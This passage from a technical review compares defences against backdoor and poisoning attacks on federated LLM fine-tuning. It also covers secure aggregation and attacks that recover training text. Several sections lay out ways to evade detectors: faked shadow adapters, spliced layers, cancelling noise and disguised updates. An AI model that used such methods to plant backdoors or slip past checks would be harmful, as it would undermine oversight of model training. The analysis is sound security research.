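|---|---|---|
| Step | 98–100% | 4.8–11.8% |
| Client | 100% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Shadow | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are based on few decisions. The client variant's figures are consistent with 60 decisions per pair of datasets, 20 about malicious clients and 40 about honest ones, as would result from judging three clients in each of 20 rounds. On that count, a false positive rate of 7.5% means three mistaken flags of honest clients. All 60 decisions concern the same ten clients.

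Twenty rounds is also when Tao and colleagues freeze the clients' weights in the step and client variants, because the probe becomes less precise as training continues. So the detection rates were probably measured when the probe worked best.

Flagging a client doesn't fully exclude it from the update. In the client variant, the formula that turns scores into weights gives a client with a score of 1 a weight of 0.13 in that round, compared with 0.99 for a client with a score of 0. If a round had two attackers with scores of 1 and one honest client with a score of 0, the attackers would still contribute about a fifth of the update.

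### Which adapter the probe scores

The shadow variant has the best results, but it scores an adapter that the server never adds to the model. Each client trains this shadow adapter alongside its real one, only so that the server can score it. The scores stay stable because the shadow adapter doesn't change with the global model.

A malicious client could evade the probe by training its shadow adapter on clean text and its real adapter on harmful text. The probe would give the client a low score, and the server would accept the harmful update at full weight. The attackers in the experiments poison their data but otherwise do as instructed, so the rates of 100% and 0% hold only for attackers who train their shadow adapter as instructed.

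A milder form of this applies to the step variant, which needs the adapter's state after every local step, while a client normally sends only the final state. Only the client variant scores exactly what the server combines, and on Qwen it had the lowest score of the three variants with this pair of datasets.

Even for cooperative attackers, the probe has several requirements:

- The server needs labelled examples of malicious updates, so it has to know roughly what the attack will look like. A linear classifier with 40,960 inputs can separate almost any few thousand training examples, so only tests on new updates are informative. Tao and colleagues did test on new text, but from the same datasets. The probe might have learned to tell BeaverTails from chat logs instead of harmful training from harmless training. A useful test would be an honest client with unusual data, such as the firm that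 probes networks for weaknesses.
- Clients must start from the same random A as the simulated clients. While B is zero, its gradient is the gradient of the full matrix multiplied by Aᵀ, so the same text produces a different change in B if A is different. The server can send everyone the same A, but Tao and colleagues warn that real federations may find this hard to guarantee.
- Each base model needs its own probe, because different models produce different patterns of updates even on identical data.
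- The probe has to cope with drift. As the global adapter changes over the rounds, honest and malicious updates both move away from the examples it learned from.

### An outside test of the probe

In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the probe in a federation whose task changes over time. They again used Llama 3.1 8B and ten clients, three of them malicious, with three clients per round. The federation trained for 100 rounds on each of four subjects in turn: physical and public safety, privacy, deception, and digital security. The table gives the percentage of answers that MD-Judge rated safe after each subject, averaged over the subjects covered so far.

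| Rule | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 41.3 | 59.4 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| FLAME | 59.2 | 69.0 | 48.9 | 58.3 |
| LASA | 49.0 | 68.4 | 46.4 | 55.7 |
| Probe, step | 85.3 | 93.5 | 53.1 | 93.7 |
| Probe, client | 57.6 | 71.7 | 47.5 | 74.9 |
| Probe, shadow | 48.3 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 95.3 |
| Safe-FCL | 92.3 | 96.6 | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The shadow variant, which had made almost no mistakes in the original study, did worse than FLAME after the first subject. The step variant fell by 40 points after the third subject and recovered after the fourth. Such swings would worry an operator more than a steady moderate score, because nobody could predict which subject the probe would fail on. FLAME beat plain averaging at every stage, by 6 to 18 points. In the original study, it had changed the MD-Judge score on Llama by less than 4 points in either direction.

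Ma and colleagues are promoting a competing method, a detector that keeps learning from labelled updates as the subject changes, while a constraint preserves what it learned earlier. The 0.64-point advantage they highlight was measured only after the fourth subject, and is much smaller than the method's advantage at earlier stages.

Their method shares the shadow variant's weakness. It scores a training run that is separate from the update the client submits. It also checks the submitted update, module by module, against past behaviour, using the product BA. But it scales each module by

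g = exp(−λ(1 − s)D)

where D measures how unusual the module is, λ is a constant and s is the client's safety score from the separate run. If a client fakes a clean run and gets s = 1, then g is 1 however large D is, so the second check has no effect.

### Malicious clients that resemble one another

FedGraph, the defence by Chen and colleagues, needs no labelled examples. They tested it on backdoors in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with all ten clients in every round and four of them malicious. FedGraph has three steps:

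1. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links the client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the graph.
3. It clusters these descriptions with HDBSCAN. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so at least six of ten. The server drops everyone outside it.

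The comparison covers FLAME and FreqFed, both of which cluster clients with HDBSCAN. Before clustering, FreqFed applies a discrete cosine transform to each client's parameters, as image compression does to pixels, and keeps only the low frequencies. Unlike pixels, an adapter's parameters have no natural order, so the low frequencies amount to a fixed summary of the numbers.

The table shows what percentage of malicious clients and of honest clients each defence flagged on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The attackers wanted the model to insult the user whenever a trigger appeared.

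| Trigger | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 7.5 / 60.8 | 37.5 / 41.7 | 95.0 / 1.7 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 31.3 / 42.5 | 5.0 / 60.8 | 100 / 0 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 13.8 / 50.8 | 27.5 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 3.3 |
| Three words together | 31.3 / 40.0 | 1.3 / 62.2 | 97.5 / 1.7 |
| Any one of three words | 11.3 / 53.3 | 45.0 / 49.5 | 92.5 / 5.0 |
| Average | 19.0 / 49.5 | 23.3 / 51.7 | 95.5 / 2.3 |

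Chen and colleagues give FLAME's average true positive rate as 15.9%, but that figure leaves out one of the five attacks.

FLAME and FreqFed did worse than chance, because they flagged honest clients more than twice as often as malicious ones. On average, FLAME kept 3.2 of the four attackers and 3.0 of the six honest clients, which raised the malicious share of participating clients from 40% to about 52%, or 53% using the published detection rate of 15.9%. FreqFed raised the share to 51%, while FedGraph lowered it to 3%.

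In line with the detection rates, attack success averaged over the five triggers was 68% with plain averaging, 74% with FLAME, 72% with FreqFed and zero with FedGraph. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise after filtering, but these steps evidently didn't counteract the updates from attackers its filter missed.

Both older defences kept about six clients on average, the smallest possible majority, which suggests why they failed. If the four attackers' updates lie close together and the honest ones are scattered, the densest group of six consists of the four attackers and their two nearest honest neighbours. A rule that selects the densest majority would then keep the attackers nearly every time.

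Other defences also failed. Attacks still succeeded 47 to 91% of the time against the geometric median. Random noise strong enough to guarantee privacy stopped every attack but turned the model's answers into gibberish.

### What the graph detects

Chen and colleagues explain FedGraph's success with the idea behind FoolsGold, that attackers with a shared goal send unusually similar updates. The two example graphs they describe only partly support this. In one, the four attackers are all linked to one another and the six honest clients have no links. In the other, the honest clients are all linked too, and more closely than the attackers are.

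FedGraph separates the groups in both cases by keeping the majority whose positions in the graph match, whether its members are tightly linked or not linked at all. This matters for federations unlike the one in the experiments.

Like FoolsGold, FedGraph is weak against a lone attacker. If the honest clients have no links, the attacker has none either, so its description is identical to theirs. With one malicious client among ten, FedGraph caught it in only 30 to 40% of cases and flagged 8 to 14% of honest clients, so about three out of four flags fell on an honest client.

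FedGraph could also drop honest clients whose data differs from the majority's. Six hospitals and four law firms, for example, could produce exactly the second graph, with the law firms in the attackers' place. The experiments don't test this, because the honest clients differed only in the length of their texts.

A single malicious client usually had little success in these experiments. Under plain averaging, three of the five attacks never succeeded, and the average success rate was 10%, but the trigger that combined three words still worked 37% of the time. FedGraph reduced this to 1%, so detecting an attacker in some rounds can be enough to prevent a backdoor.

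Detection didn't improve steadily as attackers were added. With three malicious clients, the date trigger went undetected in five of six cases, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more than under plain averaging.

### FedGraph's claims and its results

FedGraph reduced attack success to below 10% in most tests, but the date trigger still removed refusals in 21% of cases on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 18% on Mistral 7B. These two results don't match Chen and colleagues' claim that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%.

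In attacks on sentiment classification, the trigger is meant to make the model call a positive film review negative. With FedGraph, the attack success rate for LLaMA2-7B-Chat still averaged about 40%. The rate was also about 40% without the trigger, so the backdoor probably did not survive. Either the model was a poor classifier or some of the test reviews really were negative. Under plain averaging, the trigger raised the rate from 45% to 72%, so FedGraph removed the trigger's effect.

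They also say that uneven data makes attacks more effective. Their measurements show the opposite:

| Dirichlet parameter | Malicious flagged by FedGraph | Honest flagged by FedGraph | Attack success, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.3% | 5.0% | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 2.8% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.0% | 67.7% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 0.7% | 72.9% |
| Even split | 91.8% | 3.0% | 66.2% |

The text gives 61.8% for a parameter of 0.1, but that figure belongs to 0.5. The evidence for a drop in attack success is not very strong either. A parameter of 100 gives almost the same data as an even split, yet the two differ by nearly 7 points in both attack success and detection, so differences of about that size may be noise. Most of the gap between the most uneven data and the even split comes from a single attack, which any of three words can trigger. Without that attack, the averages are 68%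 and 70%.

FedGraph caught fewer attackers when the clients' data was most uneven, mainly because it missed 44% of those using the date trigger. This agrees with the theory that differences between clients make detection harder. Even so, every attack in that setting ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

The perplexity figures, which are meant to measure ordinary usefulness, are hard to believe. Perplexity was about 256,000 with plain averaging, 101,000 with FLAME, 459,000 with FreqFed and 353 with FedGraph. LLaMA2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. The poisoned model can list five musical instruments, which a model with eight times that perplexity couldn't do. Even 353 is far too high, since Dong and colleagues measured about 15 for an unattacked LLaMA-7B. These figures can't show whether FedGraph preserves the model's usefulness.

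### The same updates, different results

The safest conclusion from the two studies is that FLAME had the information it needed to detect the attackers but wrongly treated close agreement between clients as a sign of honesty. FLAME and FedGraph both start from cosine similarities between clients and both use HDBSCAN, but in the same federation FLAME flagged 19% of attackers and FedGraph flagged 96%.

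Safe-FedLLM's client variant supports the same point with a single client's final update. Its probe needs only about 1% of that update to distinguish harmful from ordinary training, at least on familiar datasets. So even in models of this size, updates contain enough information to identify attackers who simply train on bad data. The older rules lack a suitable reference to compare updates against, such as labelled examples or the structure of the whole group.

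A few results suggest that the older rules sometimes work. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that Krum cut the success rate of a fixed-trigger backdoor from 91.3% to 23.4%, and that a system including a coordinate-wise median filter cut it to 6.8%, with a fifth of clients malicious. These figures are much better than those for similar rules in the two studies above. The lower share of malicious clients may explain some of the difference, since Krum's guarantee holds at 20% but not at 40%.

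### Detectors that prompt the model

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies federations without a server. Sixteen participants each exchange adapters with three neighbours and average what they receive. One participant trains on requests containing "BadMagic" paired with refusals, so that other participants' models will refuse any request with that word. Without a defence, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63% of such requests, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example.

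The CHORUS paper compares its own detector, CHORUS, with AlignIns on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, using very uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). AlignIns, a recent detector designed for image classifiers, measures the direction of each update and checks whether the signs of its largest values agree with the majority. CHORUS prompts each adapter and examines the answers.

| Detector | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged |
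|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | 75.0–96.8% | 34.3–37.3% |
| CHORUS | 100% | 0.1–4.7% |

AlignIns catches most attackers, so the direction of an update is informative here too. But it rejects any adapter whose score is more than one standard deviation from the median, and at least one adapter nearly always is, whether or not there is an attacker. Comparing adapters across all sixteen participants didn't help, because it would have flagged 48% of honest adapters in the first round.

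CHORUS applies two tests. In the first, a participant gives the adapter a few examples, one of which pairs a request containing a random word with a refusal, and then makes another request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter is far more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though the random word isn't the attacker's trigger. In the second test, participants collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes after it appears in an example. The probability rises a lot for a clean adapter but hardly at all for one that has memorised the phrase. Each test alone missed 8 to 10% of malicious adapters in the main setting, but together they missed none.

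These tests compare an adapter with the participant's own adapter rather than with a cluster of others, so unusual honest data should matter less. Unlike ordinary behaviour checks, they also work when the defender doesn't know the trigger. However, training took three to four times as long. CHORUS tests specifically for memorised refusals, so a backdoor that inserts insults or faulty code would need different tests.

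Biswas and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on labelled adapters. It reliably caught an attacker who ignored its neighbours' adapters. When the attacker averaged them in as the other participants did, the classifier caught none of 22 adapters, although the backdoor worked every time. It had learned to detect participants that didn't average, rather than backdoors. Methods like Safe-FedLLM may have the same weakness.

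### Other signals, and poison without an attacker

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a model. The server compares each client's changes to these layers with the latest changes from all known clients, and splits the clients into two groups if the data suggest there are two. It needs no labels and no estimate of the number of attackers. In a test with 200 clients, 40% of which trained on wrong words, the method produced models with lower perplexity than any of six other methods did. But the clients trained complete models from scratch. Ordinary LoRA freezes the normalisation layers, so in most federated fine-tuning there wouldn't be any changes to compare.

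All these methods assume that the harm comes from particular clients. Poisoned text may instead be scattered through the data of clients who don't know they have it, for example because they collected it from the same websites. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study in which poison was spread over ordinary clients and made up less than 10% of the data. The attack success rate was above 85%, and existing federated defences missed the attack. There is then no malicious client to flag, and removing every affected client might leave none. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore has clients look for poisoned examples in their own data, with help from information shared across the federation.

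### Attackers who know the detector

Neither Tao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who designs updates to evade their detector, as AugMP does to stay within distance and similarity limits. Chen and colleagues argue that such an attacker would struggle to hide without undermining the attack, because using fewer clients or less poison weakens it, and doubling the update's length to compensate made the model produce nonsense. But these are crude ways to hide, and both detectors seem vulnerable to better ones.

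The probe uses only the first layer's B matrices. An attacker could train one adapter honestly and another on harmful text, then submit the honest first layer with the other 31 layers from the harmful adapter. The probe's input would then be exactly what an honest client would send. The attack would probably lose little strength, though nobody has tested this.

Attackers could evade FedGraph by adding noise that cancels out in the average, as Fung and colleagues described for FoolsGold. If two identical updates each receive independent noise half as long as the update itself, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, the point at which FedGraph stops linking them. The attackers would then look like honest clients if the honest clients have no links either. If honest clients are closely linked, the attackers would have to imitate the majority instead.

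Biswas and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in a single training run. Their attacker knew the random words used in CHORUS's first test and trained its adapter to answer normally when they appeared. CHORUS still excluded it by round 5. When the neighbours checked again in round 15, the first test would have readmitted it, with scores of 0 to 17% against a threshold of 25%, and only the second test kept it out. The attacker hadn't trained against the second test, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it had.

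*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence on evasion, though its aim isn't harmful. It aims to let honest clients prove later that a model was trained on their text. The clients train on text with a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the choice of words, and the server tries to filter it out, since from the server's side this looks much like poisoning.

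The strongest filter tested was RandEigen, a method from high-dimensional robust statistics that projects the updates onto random subspaces and removes outliers there. It is reportedly the only rule of its kind known to achieve its theoretical guarantee at the scale of language models. RandEigen removed existing watermarks that had survived plain averaging and two older robust methods. Making the watermarked updates smaller didn't get them past the filter, because they still pointed in an unusual direction.

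Huang and colleagues let each client disguise its update. The client keeps the watermarked text but adjusts the numbers that represent its words inside the model until the gradient is close to the client's estimate of an honest one. The remaining deviation is small but always points the same way, so it accumulates over the rounds. With 13.3% of the data watermarked, a model fine-tuned under RandEigen showed a watermark signal so strong that chance would produce it about once in 20 billion cases. With 3.3% watermarked, chance would produce the observed signal about once in 55 cases.

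Unlike AugMP's attacker, these clients never see anyone else's update. A faint bias in wording is much easier to preserve than a backdoor or the loss of refusals, so the result doesn't prove that a harmful update would also evade detection. But the method for disguising the update doesn't depend on what the text teaches, so an attacker could try it with harmful examples.

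## What is known about real federated systems

Most experiments with poisoned language models simulate about ten clients, three or four of them malicious. Operators have documented real systems that are quite unlike these simulations. The systems that train on private text use models far smaller than LLaMA2-7B, and public text is used when the model has billions of parameters.

### Keyboards, hospitals and banks

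The best-documented system trains models for features such as next-word prediction in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an older and a newer version. In the older one, each phone computed its own update. Training a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million phones in total. In the newer version, phones upload encrypted training data and Google's servers do the training inside protected hardware. For Japanese, it collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days. Phones take part while charging and on Wi-Fi, unless their owners opt out.

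The newer system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is about 800 times larger, but its rank-8 update contains 3.4 million numbers, fewer than a full update of the largest Gboard model.

Apple has built a similar system for Siri and its keyboard. Daly and colleagues also cite federations of hospitals and banks, but the hospitals use theirs to outline tumours in medical images and the banks use theirs to look for payment fraud, so neither appears to train a language model. Federated language models for hospitals still seem to be at the research stage. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) uses LoRA to adapt models that extract information from clinical notes, and reports large gains over BERT, an older, smaller language model. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that most research on federated language models concerned feasibility. Some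 institutions may run such federations without publishing anything.

### Open training runs

Volunteers train models with billions of parameters together over the internet, but they mostly pool computing power, not private data. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained for 40 days on public web text. Anyone could join the run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports an open run for a 72-billion-parameter model. Two other projects, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants.

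Open admission lets an attacker join easily, perhaps with several machines. But unlike a federation of hospitals, these runs use public text, so the operator can repeat a participant's calculation and compare the results. If the operator also hands out the text at random, honest updates differ mainly by sampling noise, which is the situation distance-based rules were designed for.

### The incident record

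A brief news search found no documented case of poisoning in a deployed federated system. The closest result was a Microsoft report, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Those attacks work through files that developers obtain from others, not through client updates.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Operators can also miss a loss of accuracy. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model reaches 78 to 82% accuracy and its operator never learns that it could have reached 85%. A company that discovered an attack might not disclose it. If one attack in twenty became public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten attacks all went unreported. But few federated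 language models seem to exist, so there may have been few attempts.

### Attackers among millions of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that at most 0.1% of phones in a federated system would be malicious in attacks that use bad data, and at most 0.01% in attacks that send crafted updates. Researchers usually assume 20 to 50%. The estimates rest partly on cost. At the paper's price of $25 per phone, controlling a quarter of Gboard's billion installations would cost over $6 billion, and controlling 0.01% would cost $2.5 million.

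However, an attacker only needs a small share of the phones that train one particular model. For the Japanese model, 0.01% of 17.8 million phones is 1,780 phones, which would cost about $45,000. The attacker would still have to maintain them and get them past Google's checks. In the older system, phones that were available more often were more likely to be selected, so an attacker's permanently charging phones could have had more influence than the same number of ordinary phones. The newer system uses all the uploads about equally often.

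Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of 34,000, 1,000 and 5,000 clients on the three datasets below. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

| Data | No attack | Bad data, 0.1% malicious | Crafted updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The results for bad data support this, but crafted updates lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. The figures are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives the accuracy loss on handwritten characters as about two points for crafted updates and five for bad data. The photograph result also can't describe a real federation of 1,000 clients, because 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client.

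Their measure also favours plain averaging, because it takes the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Without a defence, one enormous crafted update can ruin the model as soon as the server selects the attacker. In the handwriting experiment, with 50 clients per round, that would happen about once in 200 rounds, so the model has time to become accurate first. With 6,500 phones per round, as in Gboard, nearly half of all rounds would include an attacker.

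The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which would have to compare the updates from 21 million pairs of phones in each Gboard round. Google's system needs a similar limit anyway for differential privacy, which caps each phone's influence and adds random noise.

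But all these attacks are designed to lower overall accuracy, and none was tested on a language model. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an earlier attack that planted a backdoor in a next-word prediction model and succeeded more than 90% of the time against plain averaging. Their own experiments don't show that clipping would stop such an attack, even in a phone network.

### One compromised member out of ten

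When the clients were institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They simulated 50 institutions and let the attacker control a small share of the customers or patients who supply the data, but not an institution itself. The attacks had no effect, even under plain averaging.

They instead gave arguments for dismissing crafted updates. An attacker would have to break into a bank and stay there throughout training, while a data thief needs only brief access. A dishonest member would risk breach of contract and perhaps prosecution.

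This makes a compromised member less likely but doesn't limit the damage one could do. In a consortium of ten, a single compromised member is 10% of the clients, 100 times the proposed limit for bad data and 1,000 times the limit for crafted updates. Members usually take part in every round, so random selection can't keep the attacker out. The experiments don't cover an institution whose whole training set is bad, for example because an employee or a supplier tampered with it.

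One attacker in ten clients is a much weaker threat than the three or four in most language-model experiments. Most of Chen and colleagues' backdoors failed with a single attacker.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison, covering 17 defences and 15 attacks, again on small image classifiers. The table averages its results over evenly and unevenly distributed data. The accuracy columns cover attacks meant to make the model worse at everything, and the success columns cover targeted attacks, mostly backdoors.

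| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Norm clipping protects accuracy but has little effect on targeted attacks. Defences work less well when data is uneven. Among defences against attacks on accuracy, only FLTrust then kept average accuracy near 80%, while the next best, DnC and norm clipping, kept it at about 66%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

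When Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied the malicious share in their benchmark, they used 10%, 20% and 48% of 50 clients, so their results apply to a consortium with one or more compromised members. The claim that simple defences are enough has not held up in such a consortium, but the benchmark doesn't refute it for attacks on accuracy in large phone networks.

### Secure aggregation

Most of the rules in these comparisons work only if the server can read each client's update, but many operators use secure aggregation to hide the updates from the server and reveal only their sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

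Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 3 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 70, clients 1 and 3 share 20, and clients 2 and 3 share 15. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds and the other subtracts:

| Client | Update | Client sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 70 + 20 = 95 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 − 70 + 15 = −52 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 20 − 15 = −31 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

Secure aggregation protocols mask every parameter of a client's update with random numbers that completely conceal the update. They also let the server complete the sum of the updates if a client drops out. Google's older system used secure aggregation.

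Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't run Krum, the coordinate-wise median, FoolsGold, FLAME, FedGraph or Safe-FedLLM's probe. It can still use RFA or retrain the finished model, as Ye and colleagues did. Secure aggregation keeps updates confidential but can't prevent clients from sending harmful ones, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes.

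### Recovering text from updates

Operators accept this loss because updates can reveal the text that clients trained on. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructs film reviews from GPT-2 updates with word-overlap scores between 93 and 99.8 out of 100, even when clients trained for several passes before sending an update. If the reviews were clinical notes, the server could read much of the text that hospitals meant to keep private.

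Hiding individual updates doesn't fully solve the problem. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recover text from the combined update, which every client can work out from successive global models. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the rules:

1. It subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the average of the other clients' updates.
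2. It finds out which words the others trained on. In some models, training changes a word's entry in the input vocabulary only if the word occurred in the text.
3. It builds candidate sentences from those words, guided by the update and by what the model considers fluent.
4. It calculates how training on each candidate would have changed the model, and accepts the candidate if the same pattern appears in the average at a consistent strength.
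5. It subtracts the contributions of the accepted sentences and starts again, because the remaining ones are now easier to find.

In one test, four clients each trained on 32 short sentences, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass. With only 32 texts of up to 48 tokens each, it recovered all of them. When the combined update covered one to four times as many tokens as the model's internal vectors have entries, the best recovery rate was 80.2%, and recovery fell towards zero as the update covered more text. The models ranged from 160 million to 6 billion parameters. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100% precision, but in a test with sentences of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

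The attack assumes full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA freezes the input vocabulary, so the attack wouldn't work on it in this form.

Clipping didn't stop the attack, but random noise did at every level tested. A large federation tolerates noise much better than a small one. Daly and colleagues measure signal strength as clients per round divided by the noise level. For an English Gboard model this is 6,500 / 5.16, or about 1,260. With ten clients and the same noise level, it would be 1.9. This may help explain why noise strong enough to guarantee privacy turned the model's answers into gibberish in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Hospitals could use less noise if they only wanted to hide each patient's contribution and not the whole hospital's.

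### Proofs about hidden updates

Cryptographers have tried to restore some checks on updates without revealing them. *ByzSFL* (2025) points out that encryption makes even a simple limit on an update's length hard to enforce, and proposes zero-knowledge proofs. These let a client prove to the server that its hidden update meets a condition without revealing anything else about it.

*Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with proofs that each update is below a maximum length, for up to 5,000 clients. It can complete the sum even when it detects a cheater. Some earlier protocols have to abandon the round in that case, which would let one malicious client block training.

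Armadillo's designers exclude large language models because they consider federated training of them generally impractical. That is reasonable for full fine-tuning but less so for LoRA, whose updates can have fewer entries than those of a phone model. The published settings would still need changing. They restrict each entry in an update to a whole number between −6 and 6 and the update's Euclidean norm to at most 512. Every non-zero entry adds at least 1 to the squared norm, so at most 512², or 262,144, entries can be non-zero. That is about 8% of a rank-8 update for Llama 3.1 8B.

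The amount of data each client sends depends on the length of the update. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients send a cryptographic commitment for every parameter, which fixes the parameter's value without revealing it. Each commitment typically takes 32 bytes. A rank-32 update for LLaMA2-7B would then need about 537 megabytes of commitments, compared with 34 megabytes for the update itself at two bytes per number. Full fine-tuning would need about 215 gigabytes of commitments per client in every round.

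A proof that an update's length is within a limit gives the server only the equivalent of norm clipping. A client could in principle also prove that it ran the training step correctly, which would rule out crafted updates such as AugMP's. But a client that follows the training procedure using harmful text, like the attackers in Ye and colleagues' experiments, could provide valid proofs of both.

### Trusted hardware

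Google's newer system relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor. They hide data from the machine's owner and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the program allowed to process its data appears in a public log. Only that program can obtain the key to decrypt the data.

Daly and colleagues designed their system for privacy. Its program computes the updates itself, so a malicious phone can't submit a crafted update, though the phone can still upload bad text. In principle, the same hardware could also compare individual updates without showing them to anyone, which would remove the conflict between privacy and inspection. Intel's OpenFL uses protected hardware at the clients as well as at the server, so the server can verify which code produced an update before accepting it. This also stops crafted updates but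 not bad data.

Training a model of seven billion parameters this way would be a large step up from 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines. Apple, Google and Meta already run large language models in similar hardware to answer users' requests, but training takes much more computation and memory. The hardware also has known security weaknesses. Hospitals barred from sharing clinical notes would have to decide whether they may upload them encrypted.
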